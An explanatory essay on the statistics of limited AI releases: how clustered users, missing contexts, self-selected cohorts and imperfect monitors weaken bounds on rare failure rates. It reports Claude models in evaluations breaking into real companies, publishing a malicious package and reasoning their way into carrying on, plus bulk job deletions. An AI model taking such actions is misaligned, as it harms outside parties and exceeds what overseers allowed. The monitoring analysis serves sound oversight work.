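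(1 − λ)^m is convex in λ, so for a given average rate, variation between users can only increase its average value. This variation therefore never raises the power and usually lowers it.

Statisticians often let the personal rates vary continuously instead of dividing users into two groups. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with average p and shape k, the number of failures per user follows a negative binomial distribution, and the power is:

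power = 1 − (1 + pm/k)^(−kN)

A small k concentrates the risk in a few users, and as k grows very large, the result approaches the one for identical users. For rare failures, k is approximately p/ρ. With a ρ of 0.1, the example cohort has a power of about 83%. The model with one susceptible user in 100,000 has the same average rate and almost the same correlation, but its power is 63%. The gamma distribution gives a higher power because it includes more users with some risk, many of them at lower rates. A developer therefore can't calculate the power exactly from the average failure rate and the correlation alone.

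### When a few users produce most of the sessions

A measure of how evenly the sessions are spread is the effective number of users. If m is each user's number of sessions, it is:

effective number of users = (Σm)² / Σm²

The symbol Σ means a sum over all users. When everyone has the same number of sessions, the result is the actual number of users. Otherwise it is the actual number divided by 1 + CV².

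If 1% of 100,000 users produce half of 5 million sessions, those 1,000 heavy users have 2,500 sessions each, and the other 99,000 have about 25 each. The effective number of users is then only about 4,000. With a ρ of 0.05, the 5 million sessions provide about as much information as 78,000 independent ones. If a single automated account produces a tenth of all sessions, the effective number of users can't exceed 100, however many other people take part.

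The chance of missing a failure also depends on which users are susceptible. For example, one heavy user in 10,000 might have a setup that makes the model fail every time. Since heavy users produce half of all sessions, the average failure rate would be one in 20,000 sessions, and 5 million independent sessions would contain about 250 failures. But the same cohort has only 1,000 heavy users, so there is a 90% chance that none of them has that setup. The trial would then record no failures of this kind, even though they are 50 times as common as one in a million.

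Real use can be more concentrated than this example. In the fiction part of WildChat, Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of users had more than 80% of the conversations. That makes the effective number of users at most about 3% of the actual number. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a larger version of WildChat, with over 2.6 million users and nearly 4.7 million conversations. Nearly 95% of those users had a single conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

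Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat over-represents heavy users, and its researchers have to identify people by internet address, which is unreliable. Copilot's data are better on this point, but they also show a small minority of users who were active on far more days than most. From their earliest conversations, these heavy users wrote more complex messages and did more programming and professional writing than the others, so their sessions aren't representative of everyone else's.

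Agents let one person produce far more work than chatbots do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used OpenAI's Codex agent in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the tokens that it and ChatGPT generated for those accounts. Among OpenAI's own staff, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on one June day, while the employee at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours by running several at once. A developer that tests an agent on its staff may therefore get much of its evidence from a few heavy users.

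Anthropic reported similar extremes when it announced weekly usage limits in July 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It mentioned people who ran Claude Code around the clock, and one user who had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage on a $200 plan.

The same thing happens in small groups. *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024) reports that 18 of 214 students produced over half of the use. That implies an effective number of at most 66 students.

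The length of conversations can be as uneven as their number. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) analysed 531,044 conversations from one day in October 2022 on Chai, a companion app. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% had more than 5,000. The tail was so heavy that the average length did not converge as the sample grew, so the researchers averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. If sessions per user had a similar tail, a small pilot would usually underestimate CV, because it would probably miss the users with the most sessions.

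Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated too. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Most users triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Among the top tenth of users, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

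Affection for a chatbot isn't itself a failure, and the classifiers make mistakes. But if a model sometimes encourages unhealthy dependence in emotional conversations, those failures will probably be concentrated among susceptible users. A cohort could produce millions of sessions and still include few of the people at risk.

### Counting users, capping sessions and clustering errors

The simplest remedy is to count users as well as sessions. If none of 100,000 randomly chosen users has a failure in 50 sessions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 33,000 on the share of users who would have at least one failure in 50 sessions. This calculation requires users to be independent of each other, but sessions from the same user can be related in any way.

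When everyone has the same number of sessions, the bound of one in 33,000 also applies to the failure rate per session, because the average share of failed sessions can't exceed the share of users with a failure. This bound is 50 times weaker than the one 5 million independent sessions would give, but it holds even if the model always fails for some people.

Sometimes the user is too small a unit to treat as an independent observation. If a model reaches thousands of people through 50 companies' applications, and failures depend on how each company sets up its application, the developer has only 50 independent observations. Even if none of the 50 shows a failure, up to about 6% of similar companies could still have the problem.

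A second remedy is to cap how many sessions each user contributes to the estimate. In the example where 1% of users produce half the sessions, a cap of 50 per user would discard almost half the data but raise the effective number of users from about 4,000 to about 99,000. With a ρ of 0.05, the effective sample size would rise from about 78,000 to 1.1 million. The discarded sessions mostly repeated what the developer already knew about the heavy users and gave those users too much influence over the average.

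Capping also changes what the average measures. When Gupta and colleagues limited WildChat to one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. Both figures are correct, the first for conversations and the second for users. Heavy users will still produce many of the sessions after full release, so if most failures occur in their sessions, a capped failure rate could badly understate the number of failures. A developer should publish both the capped and uncapped rates and look for failures in every session, including those excluded from the capped average.

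Once failures have appeared, the margin of error should allow for clustering. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to do this for tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage of text. The usual standard error treats every score as independent. The clustered version adds the products of the deviations from the average for each pair of scores in the same cluster:

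clustered SE² = usual SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are two different scores from the same cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. Miller calls the result a sliding scale. If the scores within each cluster are unrelated, the standard error stays the same. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the usual one, or a design effect of about nine. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

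In a limited release, the same formula would cluster sessions by user. Suppose the cohort of 100,000 users with 50 sessions each has ten failures, or two per million sessions. If the failures came from ten different people, the standard error is about 0.6 per million. If they all came from one person, it is 2 per million, as large as the estimate itself. In that case, the developer knows that at least one user is susceptible but has very little idea how many others are.

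When a trial has no failures, clustered standard errors are zero, just like ordinary ones, so the bound based on the number of users is more useful. Miller also recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For a limited release, that means publishing the number of users next to the number of sessions.

The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes such corrections easier to apply. It calculates clustered standard errors and comparisons between models directly from tables of test results, and was a response to the habit of reporting scores without error bars. Developers must still choose how to group the sessions. If sessions are similar because they come from the same company's application, grouping them by user will still give a standard error that is too small.

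### When to recruit more users and when to wait

A developer that wants more evidence can add users or run the trial for longer. If all sessions are independent, only their total matters, but with susceptible users the two choices give very different results. This table shows the power of the earlier example cohort and three alternatives, all with an average failure rate of one in a million sessions.

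| Who has the failures | 100,000 users, 50 sessions each | 100,000 users, 100 sessions each | 200,000 users, 50 sessions each | 1 million users, 5 sessions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users are equally at risk | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 users, in a tenth of sessions | 63% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 1 in 1 million users, in every session | 10% | 10% | 18% | 63% |

Doubling the length of the trial adds almost nothing in the last two rows, because any susceptible user in the cohort would already have had a failure. Spreading the original 5 million sessions over ten times as many users helps far more.

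Companies that test changes to websites learned this years ago. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which describes puzzling results from such tests at Microsoft, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) warned that for some measures, such as sessions per user, the confidence interval barely narrows as a test continues, so the test needs more users (excerpted in glinden, 2012). *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) gives a formula for the interval's width, in which one part of the variance persists however long the test lasts.

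Extending the trial works better if each day's cohort is a fresh random sample of traffic, because new people keep entering, including those who use the service only once a month.

Collecting more sessions from the same users is useful when the model fails only occasionally for susceptible users. Suppose it fails in one in 1,000 of their sessions. A susceptible user then has only about a 5% chance of seeing a failure in the first 50 sessions, and another 50 sessions nearly double that chance. As a rough guide, more sessions per user help until susceptible users have had at least one failure each on average.

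Waiting is essential when a failure takes time to develop. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. In *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI described risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs may be spread across many messages. One short conversation with each of a million new users would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

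Phang and colleagues ran a trial of this slower kind, in which 981 people completed 28 days of using ChatGPT. The participants who used it most had statistically significant increases in emotional dependence and socialised less with other people. They had chosen how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a symptom rather than a cause. Either way, the change developed over weeks, so a one-day trial would have missed it even with far more people.

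A developer may also have no more users to recruit, for example when it limits a model with dangerous abilities to a few approved organisations. It can then get more sessions only by giving those organisations more time, but Hicke and Tomlinson's findings suggest that many of the new sessions will resemble the old ones.

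## Contexts and people the cohort does not contain

A cohort may have many independent users and still not include the contexts in which a model fails. A session's context is whatever affects the model's behaviour, such as the language, task, tools, session length and user's state. If a failure happens only in contexts the cohort never encounters, adding more users of the same kind won't reveal it.

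### Bing's long conversations

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine to people from a waiting list. Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) reported that 71% of users' ratings of the answers were positive. It also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that departed from the tone Microsoft wanted. The day after the post, The New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

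On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. It said the vast majority of people found their answers within five questions, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company had built the chatbot for search and admitted it hadn't fully foreseen people using it for entertainment. Testing only short search sessions, however many, would not have shown how the chatbot behaved in long conversations.

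Microsoft may have had an earlier warning. In November 2022, a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was giving rude replies. Microsoft later told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The complaint may concern a different model from the one in the February preview, but it described similar hostility.

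### How missing contexts weaken the bound

Suppose that a share u of full-release use lies in contexts that the trial excludes, and that the cohort meets all other contexts in their usual proportions. After n independent sessions without a failure, the rule of three limits the failure rate in the familiar contexts to about 3/n. The trial provides no data on the others, where the model could fail every time. The overall bound is therefore:

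(1 − u) × 3/n + u, or roughly 3/n + u

If u is 1%, as it would be for a trial without Bing's longest conversations, 3 million clean sessions give a bound of 1.0001%, and a billion still give just over 1%. A trial can exclude a failure rate of one in a million only if u is below one in a million.

Few people would expect a model to fail every time in a missing context. If other evidence limits its failure rate there to q, the second term falls from u to u × q. With u at 1%, a q of one in 10,000 would reduce that term to one in a million. If the developer knows which contexts are missing, a separate test could establish that q with about 30,000 failure-free sessions in them, far fewer than the millions needed elsewhere.

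The extra term is needed only when the trial systematically excludes some contexts. A random sample of all full-release sessions will also miss many rare contexts by chance, but 3/n still bounds the overall failure rate because a failure in a rare context is as likely to enter the sample as any other failure. The bound applies to the average, so the model could still fail every time in some context that makes up less than 3/n of use. The bound also assumes that rare contexts do not become more common.

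### Estimating the missing mass

The missing mass is the share of use that falls in contexts the cohort never showed. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate it in 1953, in a paper on counting animal species. According to Good, as *STADS* (2018) recounts, Alan Turing had developed the method during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes. The Good-Turing estimate is:

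missing mass ≈ number of contexts that appear exactly once / n

For example, a cohort of 20 sessions might contain these contexts:

| Context | Sessions |
|---|---|
| English, programming | 8 |
| English, writing | 5 |
| Spanish, programming | 3 |
| English, tax advice | 1 |
| Spanish, medical question | 1 |
| French, programming | 1 |
| Hindi, writing | 1 |

Four contexts appear only once in the 20 sessions, so the estimated missing mass is 4/20, or 20%. Each of those four sessions was in a context that none of the other 19 shared, so about a fifth of future sessions should also be in a new context. *STADS*, which applies the method to software testing, uses the inverse of this figure as the expected wait for the next discovery, which here is five sessions.

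The estimate depends heavily on how the developer defines a context. If contexts are defined only by language, French and Hindi are the only ones that appear once, and the estimate falls to 10%. If every different wording counts as a new context, all 20 sessions are unique and the estimate is 100%. Ideally, the definition would include exactly the differences that affect whether the model fails, but developers often learn what these are only after a failure.

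The differences can be subtle. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two scenes that a self-driving car might encounter at a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian is resting a hand on the sign's fixed pole, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A developer that counted people, poles and stop signs separately would think its cars had already encountered everything in both scenes.

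The estimate covers only the population the cohort comes from. An English-only preview might have an estimated missing mass of 0.1%, even if half of full-release use is in other languages. Repeated sessions from the same people can also make the estimate too low. If one user brings the same unusual task 40 times, that context no longer appears exactly once, although nobody else in the cohort has tried it. Counting users per context instead of sessions would be safer.

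Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator can reliably get the missing mass (the share of use that falls in contexts the cohort does not contain) right to within a given percentage without some assumption about how common the different contexts are. The Good-Turing estimate does work when there is a long tail of rare contexts that follows a power law. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, showed that its relative error then shrinks with more data about as fast as any method could achieve.

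Software testers also use the Good-Turing estimate when a series of tests has exposed no error. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate is then an upper bound on the probability that the next test will expose one. An error that has never appeared would be a new kind of result, so it can't be more likely than new results in general. In the 20-session example this bound is 20%, while the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives a tighter bound of 14%. For a random cohort, the Good-Turing estimate is therefore more useful for judging how much is still unfamiliar than for bounding the failure rate.

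### When rare contexts never run out

In a power-law distribution, a few contexts are very common and a great many are very rare. The tail index α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the number of contexts grows as the minimum share of use for counting them falls. If α is 0.7, lowering that minimum tenfold multiplies the number of contexts counted by about five.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives a formula for the number of contexts that appear exactly once. This number grows roughly as n^α, so the missing mass, which is the number divided by n, shrinks roughly as n^(α − 1). Making the cohort a thousand times larger therefore divides the missing mass by 1,000^(1 − α). If α is 0.7, that factor is only about eight, which would reduce a missing mass of 8% to 1%.

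| Tail index α | Reduction in missing mass from a thousandfold larger cohort | Growth in the cohort needed to reduce missing mass tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 126-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 8-fold | 2,150-fold |
| 0.9 | 2-fold | 10 billion-fold |

A developer can estimate α from the cohort by dividing the number of contexts that appear once by the number of distinct contexts. Suppose a million sessions contain 100,000 distinct contexts, and 70,000 of them appear once. The estimated α is then 0.7 and the missing mass is 7%. Under another formula from Ben-Hamou and colleagues, a second million sessions would add about 62,000 new contexts. The missing mass would still be 5.7%. Reducing it to one in a million would take a cohort about 14 quadrillion times the size of the first. These figures only illustrate the scale of the problem, because a different definition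 of context would change both α and the missing mass.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) used a similar argument against relying on road tests to make self-driving cars safe. He imagined a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the car will meet each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers can fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the test will reveal only 1% of them. Fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million to just 1.01 million miles.

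Both cars would meet about 1,000 surprises during the test, so the total would not distinguish them. Good's method would, because it uses the number of kinds of surprise that occur only once. The first car would meet almost no such kinds, while nearly all the second car's surprises would be the only ones of their kind. An AI developer that fixes each failure it finds during a limited release should likewise count the causes that have appeared only once. If its failures keep having new causes, the fixes have probably removed very little of the risk.

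In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 blog post, Koopman concluded that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make self-driving cars safe enough, and that they would also have to recognise unfamiliar situations. In his later article on edge cases, he argues that companies spent tens of billions of dollars before accepting that they couldn't catch every rare case. Robotaxis now operate on public roads despite the heavy tail of rare cases, with remote human assistants helping when the software is uncertain.

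Relying on people for help can cause problems when a rare event affects many cars at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in San Francisco that December. The company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but the sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. A few cars in a pilot could have got through dark signals without any sign of this problem.

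### Unusual questions to Google

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results, had a much longer trial than Bing's chatbot. They launched in May 2023 and became broadly available in the United States a year later, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*. For the first year, people had to opt in through Google's Search Labs. Google said people had already used AI Overviews billions of times by the full launch. Within days of that launch, users were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks or using glue to stick cheese to pizza.

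*AI Overviews*, Google's account of what went wrong, reports that the company had tried to provoke failures, evaluated samples of typical queries and tested the feature on a proportion of search traffic. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" Few web pages discussed the question seriously, but a geological software company's website had republished a satirical article about it, and the Overview drew on that page. The failure therefore required both an unusual question and a shortage of serious answers, a combination that a sample of typical queries would be unlikely to include.

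The account doesn't mention the opt-in trial. Volunteers may never have asked such questions, or the strange answers they saw may not have attracted much attention. Once the feature was open to everyone, Google also saw nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce mistakes, which made unusual queries more common than before the launch.

Google reported that it found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an AI Overview. At that rate, a billion unique queries could produce about 140 violations. The figure covers content that is harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so an answer that is merely wrong may not count. It also counts each query once, no matter how many people type it. If 100,000 people see a screenshot and repeat a rare query, the number of bad answers can rise sharply while the rate per unique query stays the same.

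Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on the use of satire and user-written content. These changes addressed types of query, which is more promising than fixing one question at a time if many different questions are each asked rarely.

### A combination that no test contained

Several conditions had to coincide for Anthropic's Claude models to break into real organisations' systems in the 2026 incidents. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet available. Its instructions also set no limits on where it could look.

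The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six of those runs were among the 141,006 in the company's first review.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, but found a real company with the same name online. In four runs it broke in and extracted information such as credentials, and it gained access to several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised a company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. An early version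 of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a fuller analysis in September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its pre-release testing had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no intended solution within its permitted scope.

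When Anthropic later built such a test with a simulated internet, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These aren't failure rates for ordinary sessions, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in real use. But if the runs are independent, three would have had a 99% chance of exposing the problem in Mythos 5, while millions of sessions without this combination might never have exposed it.

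### When volunteers meet the failure less often

People who join an early trial can differ from later users even when they do the same tasks. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft and other software companies release updates to successive groups of users, called rings. People usually opt in to the early rings, which attract bloggers, developers, system administrators and other early adopters. Problems affecting groups that are poorly represented in a ring are likely to go unnoticed. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) makes the same point about location. If Uber tests a feature in a couple of cities and then launches it everywhere, people in the other cities still face a risk that the test may not have measured.

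Suppose cohort members meet a failure s times less often than later users. If the later users' failure rate is p, the cohort's is p/s. After n clean sessions, the rule of three limits p/s to 3/n, so the bound for later users is:

p ≤ 3s/n

Experienced programmers, for example, may check an agent's commands before letting it run them, and so avoid most accidental deletions. If they have these deletions 20 times less often than later users, 3 million sessions without one would rule out only rates above one in 50,000 for later users. To rule out rates above one in a million, the cohort would need 60 million such sessions.

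A trial with no failures can't be used to estimate s, the ratio of the failure rate after full release to the rate in the cohort. The developer could estimate s from an earlier model's failure rates during its preview and after full release, if both periods had enough failures, but the new model may fail in a way that affects different people. If the cohort's failure rate is zero, s is infinite and no number of sessions with that cohort will reveal the failure.

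The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed how severely self-selection can damage even enormous samples in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). The error of any sample average can be written exactly as:

sample average − population average = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and r is the correlation between having the outcome and being in the sample. In a random sample, r is close to zero. Meng estimated that in surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, r for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, because his supporters were slightly less likely to take part or to state their preference. With that correlation, an estimate based on 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, is only about as accurate as one based on a random sample of 400.

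A developer can't simply apply the same r to a very rare failure. When a failure occurs in a share p of sessions, the most negative value that r can have is:

−√(f × p / ((1 − f) × (1 − p)))

For a 1% cohort and a failure rate of one in a million, this limit is about −0.0001, one-fiftieth of Meng's figure. It is so close to zero because there are very few failures to leave out. At the limit, the cohort contains none of them, so a release can miss the problem completely even when the correlation would look negligible in an opinion poll.

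Meng's effective sample size is also misleading here. When r reaches its limit, the cohort has no information about the failure, yet the measure equates it with a random sample of about a million sessions because an estimate of zero is wrong by only one in a million. That error is tiny in absolute terms, but it equals the failure rate the developer wants to know. The factor s is more informative. Raising s from 2 to 20 moves r from halfway to 95% of the way to its limit, while the bound on the failure rate changes tenfold.

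### Choosing and weighting the cohort

Assigning users to the new model at random is the most direct way to avoid self-selection, but it exposes ordinary users to an unproven model, a risk Xia and colleagues warn about. They found that volunteers were more willing to describe problems and better at it, so an opt-in preview can still help find failures before developers use a random cohort to measure how common they are.

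Their method runs a randomised comparison of the new and old software within each ring of users. This makes the comparison fair for the people in that ring, but it doesn't make volunteers representative of everyone else. Random assignment across all users would make the cohort representative, but only of use during the trial. A two-week cohort has no sessions from a later election or blackout. A random cohort also includes few people from very small groups. If one user in 100,000 has a particular disability, a cohort of a million users will contain only about ten of them.

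Reweighting is an attempt to correct an existing cohort. Each session gets a weight equal to its group's share of full-release use divided by the group's share of the cohort. Suppose English accounts for 90% of a million cohort sessions but only half of full-release use. English sessions then get a weight of about 0.56, and the others a weight of 5. Putting these weights into the formula for the effective number of users gives an effective sample size of 360,000, so correcting the language mix reduces the effective sample by nearly two-thirds.

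Even that figure is too optimistic when there are no failures. For 360,000 sessions, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 120,000. But the cohort has only 100,000 sessions in other languages, so the failure rate there could be as high as 3 in 100,000. Since those languages make up half of full-release use, the overall rate could be 1.5 in 100,000, or about one in 67,000. In general, if every group has sessions but no failures, the bound is three times the largest weight divided by the total number of sessions.

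Weighting also requires the people within each group to be typical of it. If the preview's only Hindi speakers are programmers, giving them more weight won't show how the model answers medical questions in Hindi. If the cohort has no Hindi speakers, weighting can't make up for their absence.

Setting quotas before the trial begins can prevent some of these gaps. If a language accounts for one session in 10,000, a random cohort of 3 million sessions would include only about 300 in that language. Finding no failures in those sessions would rule out only failure rates above 1% for that language. A quota of 30,000 sessions would lower that limit to 0.01%. The extra sessions should count towards the overall failure rate only in proportion to the language's real share of use.

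Quotas require many more sessions when failures depend on combinations of categories. With 50 languages, 100 tasks and ten sets of tools, there are 50,000 combinations. Giving each one 3,000 sessions would take 150 million sessions and could rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000 within a combination. The developer would also have to choose the right categories. For example, quotas for language and task would not have ensured enough long conversations with Bing.

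For very small groups, the developer may have to recruit people deliberately, perhaps through patient organisations or schools. If a group makes up one in 100,000 users, finding 3,000 members by random assignment would take a cohort of 300 million. Direct recruitment is much faster, but the people who agree to take part may be healthier, more confident or better supported than the rest of the group. A developer also shouldn't recruit some people for this purpose, such as someone in a manic episode. Tests with clinicians or simulated users can cover some of those situations, but they replace the real person's reactions with someone else's idea of them.

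## Whether a failure that occurs is noticed

The calculations so far assume that the developer notices every failure in the cohort. In practice, an agent may delete a user's files and leave no trace except a log that nobody reads.

For a failure to enter the developer's count, the developer must first keep the session and select it for scanning. Its monitor, an automated classifier that searches sessions for failures, must then flag the session, unless a user reports the problem first. Finally, a person must read the session and agree that the model failed. If any of these steps goes wrong, the developer counts the session as one without a failure.

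### Coverage and recall

Let c be the fraction of sessions that the developer scans, and r the monitor's recall, which is the share of real failures that it flags. If the developer picks sessions at random and its staff confirm every correct flag, each failure has a probability of c × r of entering the count. At a failure rate of p, n sessions then produce an average of pncr confirmed failures instead of pn. The trial is worth only ncr fully checked sessions, so if it finds nothing, the rule of three becomes:

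95% upper bound ≈ 3/(ncr)

Suppose a cohort produces 3 million sessions, and the developer scans a quarter of them with 80% recall. This is equivalent to fully checking 600,000 sessions. If the developer finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 200,000, compared with one in a million under perfect monitoring. The chance of detecting a one-in-a-million failure falls from 95% to 45%, and restoring it would take 15 million sessions. If the developer confirmed three failures, the estimated total would be about 15.

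Monitoring coverage can vary greatly within one company. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that document, Anthropic's monitors scanned every output in some kinds of internal agent work but only a tiny fraction of 1% of miscellaneous traffic. At 0.1% coverage, even a perfect monitor would check only 10,000 of 10 million sessions, so the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 3,300. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal agent use. It also reports that the earlier system had neglected safety evaluations, where staff generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

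The formula doesn't work if the unscanned sessions differ from the scanned ones. Their failure rate could then be anything, as it could in contexts missing from the cohort. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large set of such sessions. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Because c was zero for those exchanges, the absence of alerts was no evidence about them.

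Anthropic later searched the logs it had kept and found no case in which a model had given an attacker usable help. If the search covered every exchange and caught 80% of such cases, the upper bound on their rate would be about one in 35 million exchanges. This figure does not account for many exchanges coming from the same people.

Low recall matters less if the developer only wants to discover that a failure exists, provided the failure recurs. A monitor with 50% recall has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five failures. Anthropic argued similarly in its April risk update that a model attempting something seriously harmful would probably do so more than once, so monitoring would probably produce some evidence. This reasoning holds only if the misses are independent, because a monitor that can't recognise a certain kind of failure will miss all five.

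### Nine real flags among ten thousand

Monitors also flag sessions in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million sessions, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Ten million sessions contain about ten failures, and the monitor flags nine of them. It also flags about 10,000 sessions without a failure, so only about one flag in 1,100 is real. If f is the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

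share of flags that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Half the flags would be real only if f were about one in a million, roughly the same as the failure rate.

Somebody has to read all 10,000 flagged sessions. At five minutes each, that would take over 800 hours, and the record of a long agent run can take much longer to read. Anthropic's researchers were reviewing about 50 transcripts a week by hand in April 2026, and ai.rud.is gives the same figure for August. At that pace, the 10,000 sessions would take almost four years.

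If the developer instead reads only 50 flags chosen at random, it discards 99.5% of the monitor's correct flags, and overall recall falls from 90% to 0.45%. If none of the 50 is a real failure, the upper bound is about one in 15,000, compared with one in 3 million if the developer had read every flag and found no failures.

### Adding a second stage

Developers can use a second automated stage to filter the flags before anyone reads them. In April, Anthropic reported that its second stage removed 95% of flags. To test it, staff added five transcripts to a day's traffic, all from an internal exercise in which people had staged harmful behaviour. The second stage kept four of them. The table applies these figures to the example, assuming that people read every remaining flag.

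| Stage | Real failures remaining | Other sessions remaining | Share that are real | Bound if people confirm no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before scanning | 10 | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | – |
| After the monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 3 million |
| After the second stage | 7.2 | 500 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2.4 million |

At 50 sessions a week, the reading now takes ten weeks. The second stage misses a fifth of the real failures the monitor caught, so the combined recall is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This weakens the bound only slightly, so the second stage is well worth having if its recall really is 80%. But catching four of five planted transcripts is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a recall as low as 34%, which would weaken the bound to about one in a million.

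The second stage has also missed real failures. The monitor flagged two occasions when Mythos Preview deleted computing jobs in bulk, but the second stage didn't pass them on to researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because that stage focused on more dangerous behaviour. A filter that removes false alarms about one type of failure can also remove real examples of another.

People can also reject correct flags. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use longer. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for every real failure may well expect the next flag to be false. If they wrongly dismissed one in ten of the real failures in the example, the bound would weaken further, to one in 2.2 million.

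The search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins by Claude models also had two stages. According to Anthropic, an initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again. That result is reassuring, but it is compatible with a recall as low as 47%, and incidents already found by earlier searches may be easier to find than others. The first of those earlier searches had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access.

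### Measuring recall without real examples

Recall is hard to measure when real failures are rare. In the example, the monitor misses one failure in 10 million sessions. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests and noticed few important misses. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts without relying on a model's scores. Such reading can show that a monitor overlooks common problems, but it reveals almost nothing about the monitor's recall for one-in-a-million failures.

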